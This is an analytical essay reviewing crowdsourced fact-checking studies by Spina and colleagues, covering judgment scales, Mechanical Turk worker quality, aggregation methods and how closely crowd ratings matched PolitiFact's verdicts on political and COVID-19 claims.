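# Can crowds judge misinformation? The crowdsourcing studies by Damiano Spina and colleagues

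## How the studies asked a crowd to judge a statement

Professional fact-checkers, most of whom are journalists, look for evidence for and against a public claim and publish a verdict on how true it is. Crowdsourcing means offering a job to many strangers through an open call, usually on a website that pays a small sum per task. Damiano Spina, who studies information retrieval (the science behind search engines) at RMIT University in Melbourne, belongs to a group of researchers in Australia and Italy who have tested whether crowds could do some of the fact-checkers' work. In a series of experiments that began in 2018, they paid people with no fact-checking training, known as crowd workers, to rate the truthfulness of public statements, and compared the ratings with professionals' verdicts.

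The researchers turned to crowds because there are far too few professional fact-checkers for the amount of material online. Soprano made this argument in *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), a doctoral thesis that collects much of the group's work, noting that professionals trace a claim to its source, search for evidence and often revise their verdict together until they agree. People on the internet are plentiful and cheap to hire, but the researchers themselves raised the objection that these are also the people who spread misinformation. In *The Magnitude of Truth*, a set of lecture slides, Mizzaro (2025) summarized the method as taking statements whose truth value experts have already settled, asking crowd workers to rate them in a controlled setting, and computing the agreement. He also asked whether researchers can put a crowd in the right conditions to judge. Those conditions matter a good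 deal, because being able to look up the answer makes the test very different.

Most of the group works at the University of Udine in Italy, where Stefano Mizzaro supervised Michael Soprano's thesis and Kevin Roitero co-supervised it. Udine researchers are first authors on most of the papers. Gianluca Demartini works at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. Spina is a co-author throughout, but Soprano recalled meeting him and Demartini in person only in December 2022, after years of joint work. The findings are therefore the group's work. Spina's university ran RMIT ABC Fact Check with Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, and that unit supplied a third of the statements for one of the two main studies. A Facebook research award and a grant from the Australian Research Council helped pay for both studies. Facebook had an obvious use for a cheap way of rating posts, but the group released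 its COVID-19 data publicly, so anyone who suspects that Facebook influenced the results can rerun that analysis.

The two main studies both date from 2020. The political-statements study, which the group presented at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, used claims by American and Australian politicians. *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, by Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, used claims about the pandemic, which was still in its first months. Two smaller, earlier experiments shaped the design of both studies.

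### Two trial runs

*How Many Truth Levels?*, a 2018 workshop paper by Roitero, Demartini and colleagues, examined how finely a crowd can grade truth. The researchers took 60 statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated and had ten workers judge each one on a scale from 0 to 100. They then collected a second set of judgments by magnitude estimation, a technique from psychophysics in which people may answer with any positive number. One worker might use 50 where another would use 5,000, so the researchers rescaled each worker's numbers by that worker's geometric mean, an average suited to ratios, before comparing them.

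Results from both scales broadly agreed with the experts, and the 0-to-100 scale did slightly better. Roitero and colleagues paid 20 cents for each set of eight judgments, and all 1,600 judgments cost $48 including fees. They had only ten statements for each PolitiFact label, so they treated the result as preliminary and declined to name a best scale.

The second trial, *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (2020), by La Barbera, Roitero, Mizzaro, Spina and Demartini, used a larger sample of PolitiFact statements, compared PolitiFact's own six-level scale with the 0-to-100 one, and asked workers for a link to back up each rating. Around 73% of the workers used PolitiFact itself, where they could look up the expert's verdict. Agreement between crowd and expert therefore mostly showed that workers could find the expert's web page. Both main studies were designed with this problem in mind.

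### The statements and the people who had already judged them

The researchers drew 120 statements from PolitiFact and 60 from RMIT ABC Fact Check for the political-statements study. The workers all lived in the United States, so the Australian claims let the researchers see how people judge statements by politicians they have probably never heard of. The PolitiFact claims, some of them years old, came from a public collection of more than 12,000 rated statements that the computer scientist William Yang Wang had assembled for training fake-news detectors.

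Roitero and colleagues turned to COVID-19 partly because the claims were recent. They reasoned that if a claim has been around for years, the evidence is probably somewhere on the web, and a worker may even remember the argument from the news. Less evidence is available for a claim about a new virus. Health is also more personal than tax policy, and nobody had yet tried crowd judgments on pandemic claims. The researchers took 60 statements from the coronavirus section of PolitiFact's site, dated from February to early April 2020, with ten for each of PolitiFact's six labels. One was Donald Trump's "We inherited a 'broken test' for COVID-19", which PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its label for the most outrageous falsehoods. Another, from a blog post of 10 March, was "Whole of Italy goes into quarantine", rated true.

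Choosing equal numbers of statements from each label simplifies the statistics. It also gives the crowd an unusual mix, with as many outright lies as plain truths and a majority of harder cases in between.

In both studies the fact-checkers' verdict, or expert label, counts as the correct answer. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) listed this working assumption among their limitations in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, the journal article that covers the COVID-19 study again, along with its repeats over the following months. A PolitiFact verdict is the consensus of three editors and a reporter. The site publishes only the consensus, so a worker who sided with a dissenting editor would count as wrong.

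### How many kinds of true

A judgment scale is the set of answers a worker may choose from. Of the two fact-checking organisations, RMIT ABC Fact Check uses three levels (negative, in between and positive) and PolitiFact uses six (pants on fire, false, mostly false, half true, mostly true and true). In the political-statements study, the researchers collected every judgment three times, on scales of three levels, six levels and 101 levels (0 to 100), to separate the effect of the scale from the ability of the crowd.

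The argument for a fine scale is that truthfulness comes in degrees, some of which a coarse scale can't record. But workers made little use of the extra levels. On the 101-level scale, 35% of the scores were multiples of ten, about three times what evenly spread answers would produce, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100, so a fair share of workers were treating it as a three-level scale. La Barbera and colleagues had noticed the same habit in their trial, where workers often chose a few extreme values. Workers were also less likely to finish the task on the 101-level scale, where a quarter of those who started finished, compared with about a third on the other two. Since the choice of scale made little difference to how well the crowd matched the experts, the researchers used only PolitiFact's six labels in the COVID-19 study, and showed the site's own description of each label on every page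 of the task.

### The workers

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only those living in the United States. About six hundred people took part in the political-statements study. The COVID-19 study had a hundred participants, who each received $1.50 for rating eight statements. Six of these statements came from PolitiFact's six labels, one from each, and the other two served as checks.

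The researchers say that they timed the task beforehand and set the payment with the American minimum wage in mind, but the timings in the journal version do not support this very well. Workers took between three and five minutes over each statement, or about half an hour for all eight. At $1.50 for the task, that comes to roughly three dollars an hour, when the federal minimum was $7.25. Some of that time may have been breaks. Still, pay affects who accepts a task and how much care they take, so $1.50 is best treated as a low figure when estimating the cost of crowd fact-checking.

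Ten different workers rated each statement. The researchers then combined the ten ratings into a single score, a step called aggregation, hoping it would be more reliable than one worker's opinion. Using ten workers is a convention. Roitero and colleagues defended it as a compromise between many opinions on few statements and few opinions on many, but conceded that ten raters per statement do not guarantee strong statistical power.

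Before rating any statements, each worker filled in a questionnaire about age, education, income and politics. One question was whether the United States should build a wall along its southern border. The political-statements study used the answer as an indirect measure of political leaning, alongside the party workers said they belonged to. Workers then answered three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which measures whether a person stops to think or goes with the first answer that comes to mind. In one puzzle, three farmers can plant three trees in three hours, and the worker has to say how long nine farmers would need to plant nine trees. The answer is three hours, because each farmer still plants one tree, even though nine feels right. In the COVID-19 study, 31% of the workers got none of the three puzzles right and 17% got them all. The researchers collected the questionnaire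 and puzzle answers to see later whether politics or reflectiveness predicts good judgment. They did not use the answers to exclude anyone, but they did not tell the workers this.

Of the workers who finished the COVID-19 study, 52% were Democrats and 24% were Republicans, so the sample was not balanced by party, although Roitero and colleagues called it well balanced. Nearly half had a four-year degree as their highest qualification, and another 18% had gone further. The political-statements study drew a similar crowd. The workers in both studies did small jobs on a website and were younger and better educated than the American public, so the results mainly describe people like them.

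### Looking for evidence

In the COVID-19 study, workers saw each statement, who had made it and the year. They then had to pick a label, link to the page that supported it, and write a reason of at least 15 words. The earlier political-statements study had asked for a link but no written reason. The researchers hoped the reasons would show how people reached their verdicts, but 54% of them contained text copied from the linked page.

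To find the link, workers used a search engine that the researchers had built on top of Microsoft's Bing. It looked and worked like an ordinary search engine but left out the sites that held the answers. The political-statements study excluded both PolitiFact and the ABC's site, while the COVID-19 study excluded only PolitiFact, because all its claims came from there. The filter was needed to address the 73% problem, but workers could still open PolitiFact in another browser tab.

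With the fact-checkers' verdicts hidden, workers in the political-statements study most often chose links to Wikipedia (17 to 23% of links, depending on the scale), YouTube (12 or 13%) and the Guardian (11 to 13%). Nobody chose a link from beyond the first page of results. Choices were spread fairly evenly within that page, and only about 15% were for the top result. The researchers took this as a sign that workers were looking around instead of choosing the first result they saw. They may be right, but in the 2021 journal article Roitero and colleagues attributed a similarly flat pattern among later workers to random clicking, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is correct.

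The workers' searches are better evidence of effort. The hundred workers who finished the COVID-19 task typed 2,095 queries for 800 ratings, about 2.6 per rating, and only about one query in eight was the whole statement pasted in. Most people put the claim into their own words and searched again when the results disappointed them. About 40% of the links they chose were the top result.

A harder problem is that the filter removed PolitiFact's verdicts but left those of Snopes and FactCheck.org, which are also professional fact-checking sites. Together they supplied nearly one in five links in the COVID-19 study. Snopes was the most cited site, with 11.79% of links. FactCheck.org had 6.79%, the same share as WRAL, a news site in Raleigh, North Carolina, and more than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which had 4.29%.

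Roitero and colleagues counted the presence of fact-checking sites as a good sign, since it showed workers seeking out reliable sources. It also undercuts the reason for choosing recent statements, which was that evidence would be harder to find. The researchers later examined 24 statements that workers kept getting wrong across the original run and its repeats, and found that workers had often seen a published verdict. For 13 of the statements, most of the errors came from people who had found a fact-checking page with the right label and then adjusted that label to fit their own opinion. For five others, most workers had found articles rating the claim false or worse, but chose a rating in the middle.

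The claims were also not very recent when workers judged them, between 1 and 4 May 2020. The newest was almost three weeks old and the oldest more than two months. Every claim came from PolitiFact's site, so at least one team of professionals had checked each one before any worker saw it. The study is a fair test of whether ordinary people with a search engine can reach a sound verdict on a claim some weeks after it appeared, when they could still find some professional verdicts. It cannot show how a crowd would handle a new claim that nobody has checked, which is where a crowd would be most useful. Roitero and colleagues described a crowd that judges in real time as the ideal, and their own work as a step towards it.

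The experiment still has some value, because about four in five links went to sites other than Snopes or FactCheck.org, and the misjudged statements show that people can find a verdict without accepting it. A stricter version would collect the crowd's ratings before the fact-checkers published their verdicts.

### Checks, and the people who left

Some people who do paid online work click through it as fast as they can. To screen them out, the researchers added two statements of their own to every set, one obviously true and one obviously false, and required workers to rate the false one lower than the true one. Workers also had to spend at least ten seconds on each judgment. Anyone who failed too many times could not submit the work and did not get paid.

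This test is easy to pass. A person clicking at random on a six-level scale has a 15 in 36 chance (about 42%) of putting two statements in the right order, and ten seconds is far less than the three minutes or more that workers took on average. In the COVID-19 study, workers who passed rated the obviously true statement "true", the top of the scale, 70% of the time, but rated the obviously false one "pants on fire", the bottom, only 43% of the time. Either they found falsehood harder to recognise, or they were reluctant to use such a strong label when plain "false" was available.

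Far more workers gave up than failed the checks. In the journal version of the COVID-19 study, Roitero and colleagues report that 334 workers started the task. That is the figure to use, because the original paper gives 1,113 but lists outcomes that add up to 1,136. Of the 334, 100 finished (30%), 188 gave up (56%) and 46 failed the checks (14%). Most of those who gave up, 115 of them, did so before judging a single statement, perhaps when they saw the questionnaire and the puzzles. Dropout was similar in the political-statements study, where just over half of the workers abandoned the task on every scale.

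It is common for half the people who start this kind of task to quit, and those who leave before the first statement give no evidence about their judgment. In the COVID-19 study, 219 people reached the statements, but the researchers analysed ratings from fewer than half of them. The rest quit or could not reliably tell an obviously true statement from an obviously false one. A platform that let anyone rate a post, with no planted questions and no pay to withhold, would also collect ratings from these people.

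## Combining ten judgments and comparing them with the experts

The researchers numbered PolitiFact's six labels from 0 (pants on fire) to 5 (true) and averaged the ten ratings of each statement to get a single score.

### Why they used the mean

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, the paper on the political-statements study, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) used an example to defend the mean. Suppose four workers rate one statement "pants on fire" (0) and six rate it "false" (1), while six workers rate a second statement "false" and four rate it "true" (5). The means are 0.6 and 2.6. The majority vote (the most common answer) is 1 for both statements, and so is the median (the middle value when the ratings are put in order). Either measure would therefore label both statements false, even though four of the ten workers rated the second one true.

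The researchers acknowledged a formal problem with the mean. The labels have an order but no fixed distances between them, and averaging assumes the step from "pants on fire" to "false" is as large as the step from "half true" to "mostly true". If the labels were numbered with uneven gaps, they would keep their order, but the averages could rank the statements differently. The second statement's average of 2.6 also falls between "mostly false" and "half true", two labels that none of the ten workers chose. The median is the standard choice for a scale like this.

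Roitero and colleagues argued that the labels on a sensible scale are roughly evenly spaced, and that researchers in their field routinely average ordered categories. The mean also matched the expert labels best in both studies. Majority vote did badly, and in the political-statements study it often gave statements a truer rating than the experts had.

The researchers ranked the three methods mostly by looking at charts. The mean's lead over the median is smaller in the COVID-19 study's significance tests than in the charts. The median separated two of the four pairs of labels that are two steps apart, and the mean separated none. The mean did slightly better on labels three steps apart. The mean of ten ratings on this scale can also take 51 different values, compared with 11 for the median and six for the majority vote. This helps it tell statements apart, whether or not the labels are evenly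 spaced.

In the COVID-19 study, Roitero and colleagues also tried weighting the mean by workers' political views or their scores on the reflection puzzles, so that some judgments counted up to twice as much as others. The weighting made no noticeable difference.

### How far the workers agreed with one another

The researchers measured agreement among workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected from randomly shuffled ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the political-statements study, it lay between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, for both American and Australian statements. Two workers rating the same claim therefore disagreed about nine-tenths as much as two workers rating unrelated claims.

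People have more room to disagree on a finer scale, so the researchers checked whether the scale explained the low agreement. They converted the ratings from finer scales to coarser ones in every possible way, except from 101 levels to six, where they used a sample of the roughly 75 million possible conversions. Alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15. In the COVID-19 study it was between 0.15 and 0.3, which is better but still low.

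The political-statements study also compared each statement's average scores on different scales. The correlations were about 0.55 to 0.6 for PolitiFact statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A second measure, based only on the order of the statements, was about 0.4 for PolitiFact, which means that any two scales put roughly 70% of pairs of statements in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Roitero and colleagues took this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales.

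That doesn't follow, because different workers used each scale. Two groups of ten using the same scale would also have produced different averages. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological testing, gives a rough estimate of how different. If two single ratings of a statement correlate at *r*, two averages of ten ratings should correlate at 10*r* / (1 + 9*r*). With alpha as a rough substitute for *r*, the lowest and highest values in the study (0.066 and 0.131) give correlations of 0.41 and 0.60. These are close to what the researchers observed between scales, so most of the mismatch is probably noise from having only ten raters per statement, and the scales themselves may have made very little difference.

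The same formula shows how workers who barely agree can still produce a useful average. Each rating reflects partly the evidence and partly the worker's own error. One worker misreads the claim, another dislikes the politician, and a third clicks at random. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel when the researchers average the ratings, while what the ratings have in common remains. Random clickers pull every average towards the middle of the scale, but they affect all statements about equally, so the ranking of the statements stays mostly the same.

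The group saw this effect when it ran the COVID-19 task again in June 2020 with new workers. Roitero and colleagues reported in the 2021 journal article that individual ratings from May and June correlated at only 0.33. The averages of ten ratings, however, correlated at 0.87, and the formula predicts 0.83.

Averaging can't remove an error that most workers share. If a rumour has convinced most of the crowd, asking more people only makes the wrong answer more stable. Two crowds can therefore agree closely and both be wrong, so comparison with expert labels matters more than agreement among workers.

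### How well the averages matched the experts

The researchers grouped the statements by expert label and tested whether the crowd's average scores differed between groups. They used the t-test, which compares averages, and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. The table shows how often the crowd's scores differed significantly between two PolitiFact labels, by the number of steps between those labels on the six-level scale. The political-statements study has more tests because it covers three judgment scales.

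| Steps between the two labels | Political statements | COVID-19 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as false and mostly false) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 4 of 18 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 (pants on fire and true) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Neither crowd could tell neighbouring labels apart. "Pants on fire" and "false" received almost the same scores in both studies, even though the COVID-19 workers could see PolitiFact's descriptions of the labels. This confusion is not very serious, since both labels mean that the claim is false. A more worrying result is that in the political-statements study, the scores for "pants on fire" and "true" statements differed significantly in only four of six tests.

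The COVID-19 crowd did much better, even with ten statements per label instead of twenty, which makes a significant result harder to reach. The researchers did not isolate the reason. The COVID-19 workers may have put in more effort, because their task required at least ten seconds per statement, compared with two in the political task, and they rated eight statements instead of eleven for the same pay. They may also have found more ready-made verdicts. In the political-statements study, FactCheck.org was the only fact-checking site among the most used sources, with 8 or 9% of links, less than half the share that fact-checking sites had in the COVID-19 study.

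The American workers judged Australian politicians about as well as their own when both sets of statements were grouped into three levels. RMIT ABC Fact Check already uses a three-level scale. Its neighbouring labels differed significantly in 5 of 12 tests, and its "negative" and "positive" statements differed in every test. When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six labels into three, neighbouring groups differed in 8 of 24 tests and the two ends in every test. Before the merge, the workers had seemed better at judging Australian politicians because three levels are easier to separate than six.

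### Can the crowd tell true from false?

The researchers got their strongest results when they merged PolitiFact's labels into two groups, with "pants on fire", "false" and "mostly false" in one and "half true", "mostly true" and "true" in the other. In the political-statements study, the crowd's averages then differed between the groups on every scale at p below .01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times. In the COVID-19 study, every difference was significant at that level with either three groups or two. Roitero and colleagues concluded that the crowd could "single out true from false statements with good accuracy", but was less accurate on statements in between. In the current version of his thesis, Soprano calls the accuracy "reasonably high".

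Merging labels makes sense because many applications need only a true-or-false answer, and fact-checking organisations use such different scales that researchers who combine their verdicts have to merge some levels anyway. But in the political-statements paper, the researchers merged the labels only after conceding that they could not call the scales suitable based on the six-level results, and they did so to see whether the results improved. A choice made after seeing the data can make a finding look stronger than it is. The COVID-19 study is less open to this objection because it used the same groupings on new statements.

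Merging also makes a significant result easier to reach, even if the crowd's judgment doesn't improve. In the political-statements study, labels three steps apart, such as "pants on fire" and "half true", differed significantly in only 4 of 18 tests, with 20 statements per label. If the six labels are evenly spaced, the averages of the merged "true" and "false" sides are also three steps apart, but each side has 60 statements, so the tests can detect a smaller difference. A good part of the improvement probably came from the larger groups.

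The average scores of true and false statements can differ significantly even when the scores misclassify many individual statements. If 60 false statements averaged 2.6 and 60 true ones averaged 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each group, the difference would easily be significant at the .01 level. Yet the best possible cut-off, halfway between the two averages, would classify only about 64% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

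Anyone using the crowd's scores to label posts would need to choose such a cut-off and know how often it gives the wrong answer. Neither 2020 paper gives an error rate for true-or-false verdicts based on the averaged scores. It is also unclear where to put the cut-off, because in the political-statements study the averages leaned towards "false" on the three-level scale and towards "true" on the other two. A cut-off at the middle of the scale could therefore give the same statement different verdicts depending on which scale the workers used.

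*Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024), a later article by largely the same group, including Spina, gives the political-statements study an accuracy of 0.571 on a simple true-or-false division, when guessing would score about 0.5. La Barbera and colleagues described results like this as sub-optimal, which is hard to reconcile with "good accuracy". They also list an accuracy of 0.841 for the group's second trial run, which recruited workers on the same platform. Most workers in that run had looked at PolitiFact's own verdicts, which may explain much of the gap.

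So far the researchers had merged only the experts' labels and left the workers' ratings on six levels. In the COVID-19 study they also reduced the workers' ratings to two levels, to simulate asking a true-or-false question. A six-level scale can be split in two at five points, and they chose the one that produced the most agreement among the workers. When they averaged these two-level ratings, the experts' two groups no longer looked separable on the charts.

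Roitero and colleagues still considered the combination feasible. That is a generous reading, because this version comes closest to what a true-or-false service would ask people.

The cut may have failed because it discards how strongly each worker felt, treating "pants on fire" and "mostly false" as the same. The cut that produces the most agreement among workers may also differ from the experts' dividing line. The simulation can't show what would happen if researchers asked workers a true-or-false question, but it suggests letting them answer in degrees and converting their answers to true or false afterwards.

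The evidence on individual workers is mixed too. A table in the COVID-19 paper shows how many labels each worker got exactly right. The counts add up to 198 correct ratings out of 600, or 33%, about twice the 17% expected from random clicking. But the accuracy column beside them gives only 13 to 21% for workers of different political views. Soprano's thesis repeats the lower figures without the counts, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

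The researchers also checked whether each worker put pairs of statements in the same order as the experts, regardless of the exact labels the worker chose. They reported that 60% of the COVID-19 workers got more than half of their pairs right, and took this as a sign of good agreement. The measure, as they had defined it in the political-statements study, leaves out pairs that a worker rated equally, so a person clicking at random gets about half of the remaining pairs right. Just under half of random clickers would therefore get more than half of their pairs right, and 60% is only modestly better.

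More impressively, they also found that about 20% of the workers ordered the statements almost exactly as the experts had. Someone rating six statements at random would put no pair in the wrong order about once in a hundred attempts, so luck cannot explain why a fifth of the crowd did so well. Much of the averages' agreement with the experts probably comes from this minority, with many of the other workers adding mostly noise.

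## Which workers judged well, and what happened when the task was repeated

In the COVID-19 study, about a fifth of the workers put the statements in almost exactly the experts' order. If researchers could recognise these workers in advance, they could hire only them or give their ratings more weight. The questionnaire and the reflection puzzles offered a possible way to identify them.

### Reflection, age and politics

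In the political-statements study, Roitero and colleagues gave each of the roughly 600 workers a discernment score. They standardised the ratings to make the three judgment scales comparable, then subtracted each worker's rating of false statements from their rating of true ones, so a high score meant that the worker rated true statements well above false ones. They left out statements with labels in the middle of the scale.

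Workers who solved more of the CRT puzzles had higher discernment, with a correlation of 0.154. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than once in two thousand samples of this size. The correlation is still weak, since its square, the share of the variation in discernment associated with CRT scores, is only about 2%. Older workers also did better, with a correlation of 0.125, or under 2% of the variation. Roitero and colleagues described a correlation of 0.128 between CRT scores and discernment on the American statements as "moderate", but it is also weak. Education and income made no significant difference.

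The link between reflection and judgment is probably stronger than the measured correlation of 0.154. Three puzzles give only a rough measure of reflectiveness, and each worker's discernment score depended on only a handful of statements. Noise in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. But an employer who used these puzzles to choose workers would have the same noisy scores, so the weak correlation is the relevant one for hiring.

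Liberals had an average discernment score of 0.245, compared with −0.208 for conservatives. This was the only significant difference the researchers reported between any two of the five political groups, which ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Scores varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen liberal would score higher than a randomly chosen conservative only about 59% of the time. Opponents of the border wall also scored higher than supporters (0.173 against −0.377), while party identification and views on climate regulation made no significant difference.

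Roitero and colleagues justified the wall question as an indirect measure of politics by citing a poll in which 82% of Republicans supported the wall and 93% of Democrats opposed it. But if the question works because it tracks party so closely, party itself should have predicted discernment too. The two didn't match very well in this sample, where 36.5% of the workers supported the wall and only 22.5% chose the Republican Party, so at least 14% supported the wall without being Republicans.

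Discernment also measures agreement with fact-checkers. Liberals may judge more accurately, or the fact-checkers may share more of liberals' assumptions. The Australian statements could help show which explanation is right, because American party loyalties matter less in judging them. However, the researchers reported the wall result only for the American statements and for both countries combined.

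Workers' politics can affect their judgments even if no political group is less accurate overall. In their trial run, La Barbera and colleagues found that workers tended to trust statements that fitted their own beliefs, even statements that experts had marked false. Most of those workers had used PolitiFact's site, so many had probably seen the verdict they were disagreeing with. Partisan errors cancel out in an average only if the two sides are about equally strong, and both main studies had roughly two Democrats for every Republican.

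### What the COVID-19 study found about the same questions

In the COVID-19 study, Roitero and colleagues found that workers' CRT scores had no significant effect on their accuracy. They measured accuracy with CEM-ORD, a metric for ordered categories that penalises large errors more than small ones. The only political group that did significantly worse was the "very conservative" workers, who scored below both the "conservative" and the "very liberal" workers.

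Only nine workers called themselves very conservative. Four of them matched none of the experts' six labels. A fifth, who had solved none of the reflection puzzles, matched all six, the only perfect score in the study. With so few people, one or two different recruits could have changed the result.

The finding that CRT scores made no difference is also shaky, because the paper's accuracy figures conflict with its counts of correct answers. The table below compares the printed figures with the accuracy calculated from those counts.

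| Group | Workers | Printed accuracy | Accuracy from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 9 | 13% | 20% |
| Conservative | 15 | 21% | 29% |
| Moderate | 26 | 20% | 28% |
| Liberal | 33 | 16% | 36% |
| Very liberal | 17 | 21% | 44% |
| No puzzles solved | 31 | 14% | 28% |
| One puzzle solved | 34 | 22% | 27% |
| Two puzzles solved | 18 | 21% | 40% |
| All three solved | 17 | 15% | 46% |

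If the counts are right, the number of labels matched correlates at about 0.31 with the number of puzzles solved, twice the figure in the political-statements study, and at about 0.30 with political views, numbered from very conservative to very liberal. The counts are at least consistent with one another and show the same trend as the larger study. But the CEM-ORD scores vary almost as little between groups as the printed accuracy does, staying between 0.46 and 0.53. Someone would have to check the public data to determine whether the counts are right.

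The group's conclusion changed between publications. In 2020 the researchers wrote that workers' political background was "indicative of label quality". In the 2021 journal article, Roitero and colleagues used the same May ratings but concluded that the link between questionnaire answers and quality was slight and never statistically significant, and they advised researchers not to rely on such answers. Earlier in the article, however, they reported the very conservative workers' lower scores as significant.

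The advice is still reasonable, because nine people are too few to justify a hiring rule. The researchers also cited their failed attempt to improve the averages by weighting workers, but that attempt was unlikely to work. The nine very conservative workers supplied, on average, fewer than one of the ten ratings for each statement. Halving the weight of one rating in ten reduces its share of the average from 10% to about 5%, which rarely changes the result much.

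### Four rounds with new workers

Roitero and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 task in June, July and August 2020 with the same 60 statements. Each time, they recruited 100 workers who had not completed an earlier round. The later workers did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better because people would have had more time to learn which claims were true.

The June averages closely resembled those from May, but the similarity faded in later rounds. Individual ratings from May correlated at 0.33 with those from June, 0.20 with those from July and 0.10 with those from August. In May and June, the crowd's typical score rose with the experts' labels, except for the two lowest labels, which workers confused in every round. This pattern weakened in July and more clearly in August, but it reappeared when the researchers pooled the ratings of all 400 workers.

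To find out why workers kept misjudging 24 of the statements, the researchers read the reasons workers gave for their ratings. They classed an answer as noise if the link was unrelated to the statement and the written reason did not explain the rating. Some workers had linked to a Wikipedia page defining "truthfulness" or to a website for making flashcards.

| | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
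| Average time per statement, in seconds | 222 | 168 | 182 | 140 |
| Share of starters who failed the checks | 14% | 15% | 27% | 19% |
| Noise answers on the 24 statements | 27 | 42 | 102 | 166 |
| Other answers on the 24 statements | 159 | 166 | 97 | 54 |
| Noise as a share of these answers | 15% | 20% | 51% | 75% |

By August, three-quarters of these answers were noise, all from workers who had passed the checks and been paid. The share may be lower for the other 36 statements, because the researchers chose these 24 for their large errors. But a worker who linked to a flashcard site for one statement is unlikely to have researched the others carefully.

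Roitero and colleagues removed the noise answers and found that the averages hardly changed. This offers only limited reassurance, because they compared the result with the chart for May, when there was the least noise to remove.

The COVID-19 study published in 2020 used only the May workers, who took the most time and produced the least noise of the four groups. If the researchers had run the task only in August, they would probably have judged crowds much less favourably. Results from one round of 100 workers are therefore a poor guide to how the next 100 will perform, even on the same website with the same pay and instructions.

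### Elapsed time or different people?

In the abstract of the 2021 article, the researchers wrote that the "time-span has a major effect" on the quality of the judgments. Their analysis suggests that this effect came from the workers rather than from claims becoming harder to judge as they age.

In every round, workers made larger errors on statements from late March and April than on statements from February and early March. If age made claims harder to judge, workers should have made the largest errors on the oldest ones. The researchers invited people from earlier rounds to repeat the task. These returning workers' errors stayed about level from month to month, while new workers' errors grew. In his thesis account of the study, Soprano also attributes the growing errors to declining worker quality and finds no apparent effect of elapsed time.

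Time may more plausibly have mattered by changing the available evidence. When two workers searched for the same statement word for word, their top ten results had about 64% of websites in common if they worked in the same round, and 42% if they worked in different rounds. New workers in August were therefore looking at different pages from the May workers. But returning workers in August used the same search engine, and they did not get worse.

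Roitero and colleagues also concluded that rounds closer in time gave more similar results. This holds for May and June but not for July and August, which are just as close and whose individual ratings had the lowest correlation of any pair, at 0.08. Workers clicking at random could explain this, since their ratings would disagree however close the rounds were.

The researchers did not establish why worker quality fell. Their recruitment rule may have contributed, since each round excluded people who had finished earlier ones. The most conscientious workers may have taken the task first. But by August the rule had excluded only 300 people from a large marketplace, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

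Most of the August answers to the 24 difficult statements were worthless, but no one could have predicted this from the workers' questionnaire answers about age, education and politics. The researchers compared the four groups' backgrounds and judged the population homogeneous and the rounds comparable. Answers about the border wall and taxes had the largest effects on accuracy, and even those were small.

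Workers' behaviour during the task was more informative. In August, an unusual number of links came from the eighth, ninth and tenth search results, probably because workers scrolled to the bottom of the page and clicked. Subtler differences in behaviour were less informative. In May, ratings with a reason copied from the linked page had a CEM-ORD score of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the rest. Checking whether a link is relevant to the claim would catch far more bad work than asking workers about their politics, though a person or program would have to do the checking.

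### Did returning workers learn?

The researchers invited earlier workers back by sending them a one-cent bonus. Twenty-nine people returned in June, 42 in July and 71 in August. They usually received a different set of statements from the one they had rated before.

Returning workers did as well as or better than new workers on the same sets of statements in nearly every comparison. The few exceptions involved the August round and were small. Returning workers also spent more time on each statement, averaging 213 seconds in August compared with 140 for new workers.

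Roitero and colleagues concluded that people learn from experience. They also took the result as evidence that their quality checks were well designed, since returning workers could have done just enough to pass and get paid. That reasoning is fair for returning workers, but the new workers in July and August passed the same checks and still gave many noisy judgments.

Self-selection could explain the returning workers' advantage just as well. Fewer than a third of the May workers came back in June, and those who accept a second invitation to a long, poorly paid task may be the ones who took it seriously the first time. Their advantage was clearest when workers from May or June were compared with newcomers from July or August. But the May and June groups had already done better on their own first attempt than those newcomers did, so they would have scored higher even if they had learned nothing.

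The time returning workers took also fits selection better than learning. Within a session in May, workers spent 299 seconds on the first statement and 180 on the last, with no loss of quality, which the researchers interpreted as learning to judge faster. If practice makes people faster, returning workers should have needed less time than newcomers, but they took more.

The researchers did not report how each returning worker's second attempt compared with their first, which would show whether workers improved with practice or the better workers were more likely to return. If practice helps, an employer can train almost anybody by giving them more statements to rate. Otherwise, the employer has to find and keep the better workers, and more practice will do little for the rest. The researchers' advice to rely on experienced workers makes sense in either case, as long as those workers did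 well the first time.

### Where careful workers went wrong

Random answers caused most of the errors in July and August. The remaining errors depended much more on which statement was being judged. Roitero and colleagues read the reasons workers gave and sorted these errors by cause. Several statements appear under more than one cause.

Some claims were too technical for a quick search. One Facebook post claimed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now said the coronavirus could survive on surfaces for up to 17 days. PolitiFact rated it false, but workers had to pay close attention to the medical terms to see why. Other claims were too vague. "Photo shows a crowded New York City subway train during stay-at-home order" was true, but the task gave workers only the sentence, its source and the year, so they had no photo to look up and many of them guessed.

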